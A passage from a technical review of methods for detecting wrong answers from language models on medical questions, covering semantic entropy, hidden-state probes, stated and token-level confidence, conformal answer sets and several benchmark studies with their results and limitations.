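| Semantic entropy, count-based | 10 | 18 to 90 | No |
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | 10 | 18 to 90 | Yes |

If all ten answers match, the program compares nine of them with the first in both directions, for a total of 18 checks. If all ten differ, it compares up to 45 pairs, or 90 checks. The computation required depends on the checker. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers, so each check was another call to a large model. For longer texts, they used DeBERTa, a specialised entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes much less computation to run. Once the answers are grouped, agreement and count-based semantic entropy take the same amount of computation, so there is little reason to compute only one.

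The ten samples can run in parallel, so the clinician need not wait ten times as long, but the computing cost still grows roughly tenfold. With the Bayesian estimator, six samples might work as well as ten. Reasoning models raise the cost further because every sample includes its own chain of reasoning. Althoubi allowed up to 32,768 tokens per sample. Some researchers avoid repeated sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run.

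Extra runs seem to help more when answers are longer. In the *Nature* study, where answers were one sentence long, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy. On the very short answers of Wang and colleagues, mean token probability from a single run did as well as 20-sample agreement on questions with one right answer (0.81 against 0.80). A name or a date leaves little room for rewording, so token probability is less affected by irrelevant variation. The models and questions also differed between the two studies, so length may not be the whole explanation. Still, for a one-word diagnosis from an open model, it would make sense to try token probability before doing ten more runs.

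## Probes trained on a model's hidden states

A trained probe does not need repeated sampling because it uses hidden states that the model already computes in a single run. If its training data includes graded answers, it may also detect errors that the model makes consistently.

### Building a probe

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at each of them it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of questions, saves the vector $h$ at one layer and one token for each, attaches a label $y$ of 1 or 0, and fits a logistic regression:

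$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training the probe changes only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. If the probe is trained to predict whether an answer is correct, and $w^\top h+b=1.4$ for the chest-pain question, its confidence in "pulmonary embolism" is 0.80.

With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred labels, a probe can match its training data perfectly and still be useless on new questions. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure the AUROC on held-out questions. They also have to choose which token's hidden state to use. A probe on the last token of the question gives a score before the model writes anything, so a hospital could refer the question to a person instead of generating an answer. The hidden state at the last token of the answer can also reflect what the model wrote.

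### Correctness or semantic entropy as the label

A program can compute semantic entropy labels from the model's repeated answers to each training question, without the right answer, whereas correctness labels require someone to grade the model's answer to every question.

The choice of training target matters most when the model repeats the same error across samples. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, give an example in which a model had to divide a third by a half. It divided 3 by 0.5 instead and answered 6. The grouping step put all ten resampled answers in one group, so the semantic entropy was 0. A probe trained on semantic entropy gets the label "low uncertainty" for this question, even though the answer is wrong. The better the probe predicts semantic entropy, the more reliably it gives such errors low uncertainty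 scores.

For the same question, a correctness probe is trained on the label "wrong". The probe can learn to flag such errors if their hidden states differ systematically from those of right answers, but they may not differ if the model learned a misconception in the same way as a fact. The probe also depends on the answer key. In another of their examples, the reference answers for "fission" were variants of the title "Split", so a correct definition of nuclear fission counted as a hallucination.

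### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, introduced probes that predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from one greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and computed the count-based entropy $H_j$. They then split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold $\gamma$ that keeps the values on each side closest to their own average:

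$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_\gamma\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

Researchers tested probes on five models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, using questions from trivia, reading comprehension, web searches and BioASQ. The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. As a check, they gave Llama 2 7B a background passage with each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores for high semantic entropy also fell, although its training questions had no such passages.

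The entropy probes and correctness probes predicted wrong answers about equally well on the datasets used to train them, with average AUROC differences of −2.0 to +2.8 points (hundredths) depending on the model. On datasets absent from training, the entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is a property of the model itself and so is easier to find in its hidden states. A correctness probe may learn features of its training set. For example, if the model gets most cardiology questions in that set wrong, a probe can score well just by recognizing cardiology questions.

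The lead was particularly large on BioASQ, but that dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore usually low entropy. The researchers suspect that one very high score for predicting entropy there came largely from recognising such questions.

The probe requires sampling and entailment checks only for the training questions, and running it afterwards takes almost no compute. It was less accurate than full semantic entropy on new datasets, so it is best treated as an approximation.

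### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether a correctness probe can make up for what entropy misses. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ, and MedicalQA (an open-ended version of medical exam questions). A language model graded the answers. For each model and dataset, they trained on 70% of the questions, set thresholds on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%. The combined score comes from a second logistic regression that takes the entropy and the probe's estimate as inputs.

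The case for combining semantic entropy with a correctness probe is clearest for Qwen3 4B on trivia. Many of its answers had zero entropy, including some wrong ones. An entropy threshold cannot separate these answers, but the probe gave them different scores and often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.84 for semantic entropy, 0.89 for the probe and 0.91 for both together.

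Errors at zero entropy also limit how safe a system can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. Even the strictest rule, which releases only these 300, has an error rate of 20%, so a hospital that wants 5% can't reach it with any entropy threshold.

The biomedical results are less favourable to the combination. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

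| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3 4B | 40% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 4B | 36% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BioASQ, Ministral 8B | 50% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MedicalQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MedicalQA, Qwen3 4B | 23% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
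| MedicalQA, Gemma 3 4B | 17% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| MedicalQA, Ministral 8B | 23% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

According to the abstract, the combined score generally improves on entropy alone. This is true on average for the entropy scores that need no sampling, but sampled semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC than the combined score in five of these eight comparisons, and in seven of 12 when trivia is included. Most of the gaps are small relative to the statistical error of a test set of about 150 questions. The exception is Ministral on MedicalQA, where adding a probe that did little better than chance lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63. The researchers fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe, which probably made the probe look more reliable than it was.

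AUROC doesn't show how well a score works at strict safety targets, so the researchers also measured target calibration error. They set a threshold to allow an error rate $\alpha$ among the released answers, measured the actual rate $R(\alpha)$ on test questions, and averaged the gap $|R(\alpha)-\alpha|$ over targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on BioASQ, the combination reduced this gap from 0.071 to 0.061 despite its lower AUROC. Averaged over the four models, the gap fell only on trivia, from 0.084 to 0.053. It rose from 0.109 to 0.156 on BioASQ, mostly because of Qwen, and from 0.411 to 0.494 on MedicalQA. With gaps that large, neither score could keep a hospital's error rate near its target on the exam questions. These models were also too inaccurate for clinical use, so the study gives little evidence of how a probe would perform on a model that gets most of its answers right.

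### Doubt in the wording and doubt in the samples

An answer can also express doubt through phrases such as "I think" or "possibly". Ji and colleagues call this verbal uncertainty, and they tested whether it correlates with semantic entropy in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and, for part of the work, a larger Llama. They used three sets of short factual questions.

They prompted the models to hedge when unsure, and a judge model scored the hedging in each answer. They then took the questions that drew the most and the least hedging and subtracted the average hidden states:

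$$r=\bar h_{\text{uncertain}}-\bar h_{\text{certain}}$$

They rescaled $r$ to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model was answering. The model hedged more when they added this multiple and less when they subtracted it. A direction computed from trivia questions had the same effect on the other two datasets. Hedging therefore depends largely on one direction in the model's hidden states, so a researcher can adjust how much the model hedges without retraining it.

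The hedging often didn't match the semantic entropy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between them was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a set of web searches and 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places. The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch because the model consistently declined to answer 31% of those questions. Ten refusals all mean the same thing, so they have zero entropy but maximum hedging. But many wrong answers had high entropy and no hedging, and these would mislead a reader. The 70-billion-parameter version had higher correlations, between 0.49 and 0.71.

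Ji and colleagues then increased the hedging in answers they had detected as likely hallucinations, in proportion to the gap between entropy and hedging. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32% to 22% on average. Correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19% to 28%. Part of the improvement may come from disturbing the model in any direction, because on the web searches, random directions reduced confident errors from 40% to 35%, while the hedging direction reduced them to 26%. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can contain usable information about its uncertainty that its answers don't express. Training would have to close this gap. None of the questions were clinical.

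### Where in the network the signal is

The hidden states determine the token probabilities, and these determine how the model's answers spread over different meanings. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that each step can only lose information, and measured how much the lost information helps predict errors. They first trained a classifier on features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states, and finally the separate contributions of the network's components. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

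| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of samples | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus single components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Hidden states added little overall, and even less in the other two models. They helped most with errors the model made at high token probability, which fits the pattern Phillips and colleagues found with Qwen. The baseline already included 20 samples per question, so hidden states might add more for a hospital that can't sample repeatedly.

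The best layer to probe depends on the answer's length. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers worked best for very short answers, while middle layers often did better for full sentences, perhaps because the last layers mostly determine the next word. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) used a different internal signal, how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. This signal was also concentrated in the middle layers, and it was strongest at names and numbers, which in a clinical answer would include the drug and the dose.

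Before a model answers, its hidden states already contain some information about whether the answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states taken at the end of trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the confidence the models stated before answering.

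### Probes on medical questions

Errors that arise during reasoning are harder to predict from the question. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B reason through questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. About 31% of its wrong responses were to questions it got right in at least six of ten attempts. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question distinguished these errors from the others with 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

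Liu's correctness probe, which used the hidden states at the end of the response, had an AUROC of 0.72 on questions left out of training and 0.61 on a separate test set. Liu attributes most of that drop to a difference in sampling temperature. The probe still beat the other single-run scores, none of which exceeded 0.57 on the test set, but agreement across ten samples reached 0.80. Liu also tried 29 ways of correcting errors by shifting the hidden states, none of which improved accuracy.

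Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well probes transfer within medicine. They paired 500 MedQA questions with the correct answer and one wrong option each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were prompted to judge whether the supplied answer was medically correct, and the probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on textbook wording or a subset of specialties lost the following amounts of AUROC.

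| Change from the training data | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different specialties | 0.03 |
| Patient, clinical-note or colloquial wording | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The loss from wording may be larger than reported, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style, whereas a deployed probe would have one fixed layer. But many neighbouring layers gave similar results. Question format didn't explain the large loss on MedMCQA, and the researchers conclude that the probe partly learns the structure of its dataset.

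The probes beat token entropy and agreement over three samples by 6 to 11 points, but only matched P(True), which requires no training. This is a strong reason for a hospital that can already get token probabilities to try P(True) first. The probes' raw scores were also severely miscalibrated, so they need a separate adjustment before they can be read as probabilities. Because exam authors wrote the wrong answers, the study doesn't show whether a probe would detect errors that the models themselves make consistently.

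*MAGIC* (2026) applied the same idea to medical images. It fitted a logistic regression to internal features of two medical image models and detected false answers with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.89 across three datasets. The labels came from an automatic score rather than a clinician.

### What a hospital would need

Even a hospital that runs its own model may be unable to read the model's hidden states. In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, the software that ran the deployed model did not provide access to hidden states, so a probe could be used only as an offline comparison.

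Grading answers for a correctness probe also takes time. If two physicians each graded 700 answers, about the number Phillips and colleagues used for training, at three minutes per answer, the work would take 70 hours in total. An entropy probe can be trained without graded answers, but the hospital would still need some to set a threshold and check how many errors the probe misses.

The small loss across specialties is encouraging, but it was measured on exam questions written in uniform textbook prose. Another hospital will have different patients, abbreviations and ways of writing notes. Neither Liu nor Mishra and colleagues tested probes across hospitals, and the losses between exam datasets are a reason to regrade a local sample before relying on a probe trained elsewhere.

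The weights $w$ apply to the hidden states of one model, so a probe may stop working when the model changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per vector and Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, so a probe for one can't run on the other. After an update that keeps the vector length, the old probe would still produce scores, but they might no longer track errors. A program can relabel the training questions for an entropy probe overnight, but a correctness probe needs physicians to grade the new model's answers, because the new model will make different mistakes.

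## Benchmarks of medical questions scored automatically

Grading answers by hand limits most studies to a few hundred cases. Automatically scored benchmarks use hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, usually from medical exams.

The 2026 benchmark by Testoni and Calixto has 1,810 questions with four options each. Six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, have 145 questions each, drawn from MedQA and MedMCQA. The other 940 questions come from five fields that benchmarks rarely include, such as clinical laboratory science and speech-language pathology. The benchmark was run on ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including two trained to reason at length and two tuned on biomedical text. A smaller test covered three OpenAI models. The models date from late 2023 to early 2025, so the results for individual models are largely out of date.

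The study compared four scores. Two used the token probabilities of a single answer, one by averaging them and the other by combining them into the log-probability of the whole answer. The third was two-step stated confidence, and the fourth was semantic entropy over ten samples. Semantic entropy did best overall on both discrimination and calibration, and it worked well even on small models, except for two older Mistral models. The token-probability scores did poorly on both measures for most models, while stated confidence performed better as model size increased.

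The main runs used a temperature of 0.6. Repeating them at 1.0 changed the ranking of the models only slightly. The table shows the semantic entropy results at 1.0 for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
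| OpenBioLLM 70B (biomedical) | 70% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (reasoning) | 77% | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The smallest model discriminated between right and wrong answers as well as one more than 20 times its size. In the main runs it had the highest AUROC, although it was among the worst calibrated. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding outside medicine that more of the small models' errors were inconsistent, which entropy can detect. A hospital would still have little use for a model that gets half its answers wrong, even if the errors were easy to detect.

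### Grouping by option instead of by meaning

The benchmark's "semantic entropy" is calculated from option letters, without judging what the answers mean. The prompt lists the four options and asks the model to begin with the letter of its choice, and a program counts the sampled answers for each option. If eight of ten answers give pulmonary embolism and two give pneumonia, the entropy is 0.50 nats, whatever the rest of the text contains. The result therefore shows that disagreement predicts errors once the answers are correctly grouped. It doesn't test whether an entailment model can group free-text answers, which is the difficult step without listed options.

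The researchers also shuffled the options before every sample. A model that picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer will pick a different diagnosis each time, so its answers will disagree across samples. An open question has no options to shuffle, so a model that is guessing could give the same wrong diagnosis in every sample. The reported AUROC values may therefore be higher than the method would achieve on open questions.

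When a model writes the letter first, a single run gives the probability of each letter. The ten samples roughly estimate the entropy of those probabilities, apart from the effects of shuffling and the sampling settings. Testoni and Calixto didn't test this shortcut, because their token-probability scores covered the whole answer, including the explanation after the letter.

### The probability of the answer letter

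In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a model assigned to its answer letter. In 2024 they gave nine models 2,522 MedQA questions and asked for only a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models' typical confidence ranged from 90 to 100 and stayed above 80 whether their answers were right or wrong. The table gives the AUROC for six of the models.

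| Model | Stated confidence | Letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Using the probability of the whole reply instead lowered the AUROC of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.84 to 0.77, even though the reply was only a short template. This probably helps explain why token probabilities did so badly in Testoni and Calixto's benchmark, where an explanation followed the letter.

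A clinic could use the GPT-4o results to decide which answers a person should review. The best threshold for the model's letter probability let through 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. Because the model was 89% accurate, this threshold would send about 28% of answers to a reviewer, and a third of those would be wrong. Of the answers released, 2% would be wrong, compared with 11% without the threshold. Using stated confidence instead would send more answers to review (38%) and release more errors (5%).

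These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same questions. The threshold also rounds to 100%, so the rule depends on differences of less than half a percentage point, and a small change to the model could make it unreliable. Letter probabilities were overconfident too, though usually less so than stated confidence. On a licensing exam from mainland China, their AUROC dropped to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, perhaps because these models had seen little Chinese text in training.

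*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar gain from withholding the questions on which a model's repeated answers agreed least. Google's Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, answered about 68% of MedQA questions correctly, and its accuracy rose to about 82% when 45% of the questions were withheld this way. Both results are out of date because all of these models predate 2025, and models that reason before answering need a new test regardless.

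### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto had enough questions to analyze each specialty separately. The table shows some of their results for semantic entropy on GPT-4.1, along with the approximate number of wrong answers, calculated from the model's accuracy.

| Specialty | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 145 | 89% | 15 | 0.90 |
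| Paediatrics | 145 | 90% | 15 | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 145 | 88% | 18 | 0.75 |
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 90% | 14 | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93% | 25 | 0.71 |
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 94% | 6 or 7 | 0.95 |
| Speech-language pathology | 130 | 31% | 89 | 0.50 |

With the same method and nearly equal accuracy, GPT-4.1 had a much higher AUROC in cardiology than in gastroenterology. Much of this gap could be chance, because an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.07 when about 15 of 145 answers are wrong. The two smaller OpenAI models don't clearly show the same pattern. Their AUROCs in cardiology were 0.72 and 0.71, far below GPT-4.1's 0.90, whereas all three models scored between 0.81 and 0.85 in paediatrics. An average over all specialties may not hold for a particular hospital department, but these results are too uncertain to rank the specialties reliably.

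In speech-language pathology, all 13 models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing gives 25%, although some of them exceeded 90% in other fields. The dataset's creators had seen the same pattern. The questions may be unusually hard, but the similar failure of models with such different abilities is a reason to check the answer key. If the key is wrong, even a good uncertainty score will look useless on those questions.

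The calibration figures for GPT-4.1 in this field also look wrong. The average of its ECE and Brier score is 0.016, so the Brier score is at most 0.032. To score that low, the model would need confidence below 50% on nearly all its wrong answers and above 50% on nearly all its right ones. At an accuracy of 31%, its AUROC would then be at least 0.59, but the paper reports 0.50. The two figures can't both come from the same confidence scores and marks, so the paper's claim that the OpenAI models are well calibrated needs confirmation.

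Among the open models, the most accurate were not always the best calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 answered 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B 85%, but Llama's scores were better calibrated. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest type. Only OpenBioLLM 70B answered more than 70% of them correctly, but its calibration and discrimination on them were the worst of the models compared. A model chosen for its accuracy on surgical questions could therefore be the one whose mistakes are hardest to detect.

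### Signs of hesitation in a reasoning trace

Testoni and Calixto tested whether the text of a single reasoning chain can show that an answer is doubtful, which would avoid the need to draw ten samples from a reasoning model. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions, and uses of the word "Wait" in each chain. They then fitted a linear regression to predict correctness from these counts, using 40% of the benchmark questions, and tested it on the rest.

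In one of their examples, the question describes a tall young man with very flexible joints and sudden, ripping chest pain, and DeepSeek-R1 has to choose the heart murmur a doctor would probably hear. In its reasoning, the model identifies a tear in the aorta and notes that this can cause a diastolic murmur, one heard while the heart relaxes. It doubles back several times with "Wait", then claims that none of the options is diastolic, although one is. The explanation after the reasoning contains none of this hesitation and presents a smooth argument for a systolic murmur. A clinician who saw only the explanation could not tell that the reasoning was confused.

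On the common specialties, the regression came close to semantic entropy in discrimination and calibration, using one run instead of ten. It also beat the token-probability scores. On the less common specialties, it still worked well for DeepSeek-R1 but gave little improvement for s1.1.

The fitted weights suggest that each model needs its own regression. Longer reasoning was associated with wrong answers in both models, more strongly in s1.1. The word "wait" counted against an answer in DeepSeek-R1 (a weight of −0.08) but in favour of it in s1.1 (+0.07). Like a correctness probe, the method needs graded answers, but it works on text, so a hospital could use it with a rented model if the vendor shows the full reasoning and not just a summary.

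### Sets of answers that should contain the right one

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of answers, built so that the set contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% on the six common specialties. The method first needs questions with known answers for calibration, and they used 320 per specialty. The model answers each of these 20 times. If $\hat p(o)$ is the share of samples that choose option $o$, the program computes $1-\hat p$ for the right option on every question and finds the value $\hat q$ that 90% of the results don't exceed. The answer set for a new question is then

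$$C(x)=\{\,o : 1-\hat p(o)\le \hat q\,\}$$

For Llama 3.1 70B, $\hat q$ was 0.65, so the set included any option that was the answer in at least seven of the 20 samples. If the answer was pulmonary embolism in 12 samples and pneumonia in eight, the set would contain both. This set can be more useful to a clinician than a confidence of 60%, because it shows which alternative to rule out.

| Model | Sets with the right answer | Average set size | Accuracy of the most common answer | Right answer in at least one sample |
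|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% | 96.2% |

Llama's answer sets fell 4.5 percentage points short of the 90% coverage target. With 870 test questions, the standard error is about one point, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The method reaches 90% only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, and apparently they weren't similar enough for this model. Llama's sets nearly always contained a single option, so they did little better than its most common answer alone. OpenBioLLM was the least accurate of the three models but reached the target by including more options in its sets.

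The method guarantees 90% only on average over all questions, so the rate in a single specialty can be lower. OpenBioLLM reached only 86% in infectious diseases, though with 145 questions this difference could be due to chance. A hospital that needs the guarantee to hold in each department would have to calibrate separately for each one, with enough local questions.

The last column of the table shows a limit that also applies to free text. On 4.6% of questions, the right option appeared in none of Llama's 20 samples, so no useful threshold could have included it in the set. For an open question, the possible answers come only from the samples, so a diagnosis that is missing from all of them can't be in the set.

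### Why an earlier test found semantic entropy close to chance

Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) reported much less encouraging results in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53.

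They proposed two-phase verification as an alternative. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step, then writes a question to check each step. If a step states that ringed sideroblasts (abnormal red-cell precursors) are typical of iron overload, the check question might be "Which condition do ringed sideroblasts usually indicate?" The model answers each check question twice, first without the explanation and then with the step's statement provided, and an entailment model compares the two answers. The uncertainty is the share of steps for which the two answers differ, so two mismatches in five steps give 0.4.

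The average AUROC of this method was 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 of an earlier form of verification that compares the independent reply directly with the original statement. It was the best of seven methods in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.61 with the larger model. The check cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats both with and without the explanation.

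Semantic entropy scored 0.53 in one study and mostly above 0.8 in the other, and the models are a more likely reason than the questions. Both studies used MedQA and MedMCQA, and Wu and colleagues got their better results on PubMedQA. The smaller Llama 2 answered 30% of MedQA questions and 34% of MedMCQA questions correctly, not far above guessing. A model that knows 6.5% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options would get about 30% right, but more than three quarters of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Even a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would then have an AUROC of only 0.61, because it would rate lucky and unlucky guesses the same.

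This can't be the whole explanation, because at the 42% accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.77, and Testoni and Calixto measured 0.87. Exam authors write wrong options to be tempting, so real guesses may succeed less often than one time in four, which would raise the ceiling.

Differences in sampling probably also contributed. Wu and colleagues drew five samples at a temperature of 0.5, half as many as Testoni and Calixto, and don't report shuffling the options. They also grouped the samples by entailment, which can introduce errors that counting the chosen options avoids. They attribute their result to the scarcity of medical knowledge in training data, which they say leads models to confidently fabricate answers that agree across samples. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

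### Free-text answers without options

Removing the answer options makes the task more like clinical use, but scoring then requires a program to check whether a sentence matches a reference answer. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, used this free-text format on five medical datasets with seven 7-billion-parameter models, all now outdated.

Their method gives more weight to important words, such as the drug or the dose. For each word $w$, they delete it and measure how much the meaning of the answer changes, which gives a relevance $R(w)$ between 0 and 1. Deleting "apixaban" (an anticoagulant) from a treatment plan changes the meaning far more than deleting "the". If $z_k$ are the tokens that make up the word, its uncertainty is

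$$u(w)=-R(w)\sum_k \ln p(z_k)$$

Adding up the words gives a total $U_i$ for each sampled answer and an adjusted probability $p_i=e^{-U_i}$. Answers that resemble one another then support one another through their similarity $S_{li}$:

$$\text{WSE}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}-\ln\Big(p_i+\frac1d\sum_{l\neq i}S_{li}\,p_l\Big)$$

They drew $K=5$ samples and set $d$ to 0.001, so the support from similar answers counts a thousand times as much as an answer's own probability. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models.

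| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Word-sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| PubMedQA | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| MedQuAD | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| MedQA | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MedMCQA | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The new method is consistently better, but only by a few points. Both methods did best on COVID-QA and PubMedQA, the two datasets that supply a passage with each question. On MedQA and MedMCQA, where the models had to answer from memory, semantic entropy was close to chance, much as Wu and colleagues found with models of similar age and size.

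The marking rule is a bigger concern than the small gain. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference exceeded 0.5, and they measured similarity in two ways. On COVID-QA, 30% of Mistral 7B's answers were correct when similarity was measured by a language model that compares sentences, but only 8% were when it was measured by the length of the longest shared sequence of words. Picking the least uncertain of the five samples raised these figures to 34% and 49%. The 41-point gain under the second measure must come mostly from choosing answers phrased more like the reference, since the gain under the first was only four points.

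Word overlap can also miss a dangerous error. If the reference is "start apixaban 10 mg twice daily for seven days" and the model writes the same sentence with 100 mg, eight of the nine words match in order. The similarity is 0.89, so the program marks a tenfold overdose as correct. The benchmark would then penalize an uncertainty score for flagging this answer.

In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) used much newer models and included emrQA, a set of questions about electronic patient records. They studied how much text a model must generate before its uncertainty can be measured. Their main score uses logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. It adds up the largest positive logits at each token, then averages the highest totals. The method treats high totals as a sign of uncertainty. Generation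 can stop early once the set of tokens with the highest totals no longer changes.

They also trained a small network to predict this score from the question alone. The table gives emrQA results for the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and covers one of several text encoders for the question-only network.

| Estimate | Tokens generated (Gemma, Qwen) | AUROC, Gemma | AUROC, Qwen |
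|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 216, 430 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between samples | 216, 430 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Logit score, stopped early | 18, 38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Prediction from the question | 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On these records, a score computed from part of one answer did better than a method that used ten times as much sampling. Even the prediction from the question did better than semantic entropy, which suggests that much of what makes an answer unreliable is visible in the question. But a prediction from the question can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

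It isn't obvious why large logits would accompany wrong answers, and the relationship doesn't always hold. Zhu and colleagues report that the score failed for Llama 3 on emrQA, and they attribute the failure to poorly calibrated logits. The score was no better than another single-run score on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. A hospital would have to test the score on its own model before using it.

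### Withholding answers about radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tested entropy calculated by grouping answers by meaning and counting the answers in each group. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered 706 questions about medical images 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3. People graded the short free-text answers.

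| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 (47%) | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 (71%) | 63.8% |

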